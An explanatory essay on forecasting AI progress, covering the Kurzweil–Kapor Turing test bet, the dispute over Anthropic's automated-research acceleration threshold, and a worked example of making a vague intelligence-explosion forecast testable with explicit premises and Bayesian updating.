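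Alan Turing never specified the details of his test. Kurzweil (2014) recalled that he and Kapor took months to agree on them. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer has to rank at least as high as two of the three people. Each session includes at least three such trials.

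The rules proved useful in 2014, when the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory but declined. Daily Dot explained that the contest used conversations of only five minutes and did not meet the bet's criteria. With a looser definition, the two men might have argued for years about who had won.

People forecasting the result also have to consider whether anyone will organise the official test. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, has stood at 85%, while *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, on the prediction market Manifold, has stood at 60%. The Manifold question counts as a yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil won, which may explain part of the gap.

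Kurzweil and Kapor's 27-year bet provides little information. Because the prize is the same whoever wins, the bet shows only that Kurzweil thought a machine had a better than even chance of passing the Turing test by 2029 and Kapor thought the chance was lower than that. The test also measures only conversation, so a win for Kurzweil would support his 2029 date without showing that AI can speed up its own development, and a loss would not rule out an intelligence explosion.

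### Anthropic's doubling threshold

The speed of AI development is the subject of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It contains a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can meet in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

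- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The earlier rate is whichever is faster: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips, for example.
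- If the trend continues, further acceleration must seem likely.

According to its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic clarified in April 2026, after readers had found the wording unclear, that doubling means two years' worth of progress in one year. If chips and algorithms each used to contribute a threefold gain a year, the combined gain was ninefold, and doubling that rate makes it 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity.

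This is far more precise than most forecasts of an explosion, but people with access to much the same evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In August the company put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In early November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra judged that the company had crossed the threshold.

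Attribution is the hardest part, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved in the same year without AI. The causes also interact. Suppose that AI labour alone would raise the pace of progress from 1 to 1.3, that extra chips alone would do the same, and that together they raise it to 2. Each cause accounts for 0.3 of the increase, and the remaining 0.4 arises only because each makes the other more useful. AI is therefore responsible for anywhere from 30% to 70% of the acceleration, depending on how much of that 0.4 is attributed to it.

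Anthropic could randomly assign some research teams to work with an older model for a few months and compare their results with those of the other teams. This experiment would slow some of the company's work and would measure the effect on teams rather than on the whole company, but it would provide much better evidence than asking staff how much faster they feel.

The word "expect" causes a different problem. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns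 a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

A safety policy has good reason to include expectations, because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed one only in hindsight. But a threshold that a company can meet by expecting something is a poor test of a forecast. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't later check whether the expectation was wrong. Anthropic could largely solve this by publishing a predicted range for its capability index over the next 12 months.

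### Rewriting one sentence

The same requirements can turn a typical vague forecast into a testable one. If someone says in December 2026 that "self-improving AI will transform the world within fifteen years", the deadline is the end of 2041.

A forecast first has to define the event. Nordhaus's 20% growth threshold is a reasonable measure of transformation, but an economy could also grow by 20% while recovering from a war. A better threshold is a year in which the world's inflation-adjusted output is at least 20% higher than in any earlier year. "Self-improving" can mean that AI has taken over AI research and made AI progress at least five times as fast. The output threshold would miss some transformations, such as a disaster that shrinks the economy, so those need a separate forecast.

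The sentence then depends on four premises. The probabilities are invented for this example, and each assumes that the earlier premises have come true.

1. By the end of 2032, AI can replace the whole research staff of a leading AI company at a competitive cost: 80%.
2. Within two more years, AI progress is at least five times as fast as before: 60%.
3. The resulting AI can do most other work, including physical work through robots: 60%.
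4. Companies build and use enough of it to raise world output by 20% in a year before the end of 2041: 40%.

Multiplying the four gives about 12%. A forecaster who finds that too low has to say which premise deserves a higher number.

The next step is to check where the date came from. The fifteen years now consist of six to automate research, two for progress to accelerate and seven for the economy to respond. Trends in how much AI speeds up engineers could support the six years, but the seven need different evidence. If the economy needs a thousand times as many robots, their number must double ten times in seven years, or about once every eight and a half months. A forecaster with no reason to expect that pace probably chose fifteen because it is a round number.

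Raising the probability of the first premise from 80% to certainty increases the forecast's overall probability only from 12% to 14%, while raising the last from 40% to 80% doubles it to 23%. Learning how fast people can build and adopt robots is therefore more useful for this forecast than settling exactly when AI will automate research. The second premise depends on the returns to research and the supply of chips for experiments, and the third on how well skill at AI research carries over to other work.

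Hanson's history of growth has two great accelerations, farming and industry, in roughly 12,000 years, which gives a base rate of about 0.25% for any fifteen-year period. To get from there to 12%, a forecaster needs evidence about AI that is about 50 times as likely if the transformation is coming by 2041 as if it isn't. This is a strong claim but not an absurd one, because machines did no research in any earlier period, but the forecaster has to name the evidence.

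Finally, the forecaster needs an observation that would lower confidence well before 2041. Years without a transformation won't do this at first, because on this schedule none is due before 2034. A better sign would be a stall in AI research itself. Suppose independent assessors find at the end of 2029 that no leading company is improving its AI at more than twice its pace before 2025. The forecaster might give this a 15% chance if the transformation is coming by 2041 and a 60% chance if it isn't. The 12% should then fall to

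(0.12 × 0.15) / (0.12 × 0.15 + 0.88 × 0.60) = 3.3%

If the assessors find a faster pace instead, confidence should rise to about 22%. The rewritten forecast reads:

> There is a 12% chance that, by the end of 2041, AI will take over AI research, make AI progress at least five times as fast, and raise the world's yearly output at least 20% above that of any earlier year. If, at the end of 2029, no leading company is improving its AI at more than twice its pre-2025 pace, the chance falls to about 3%.
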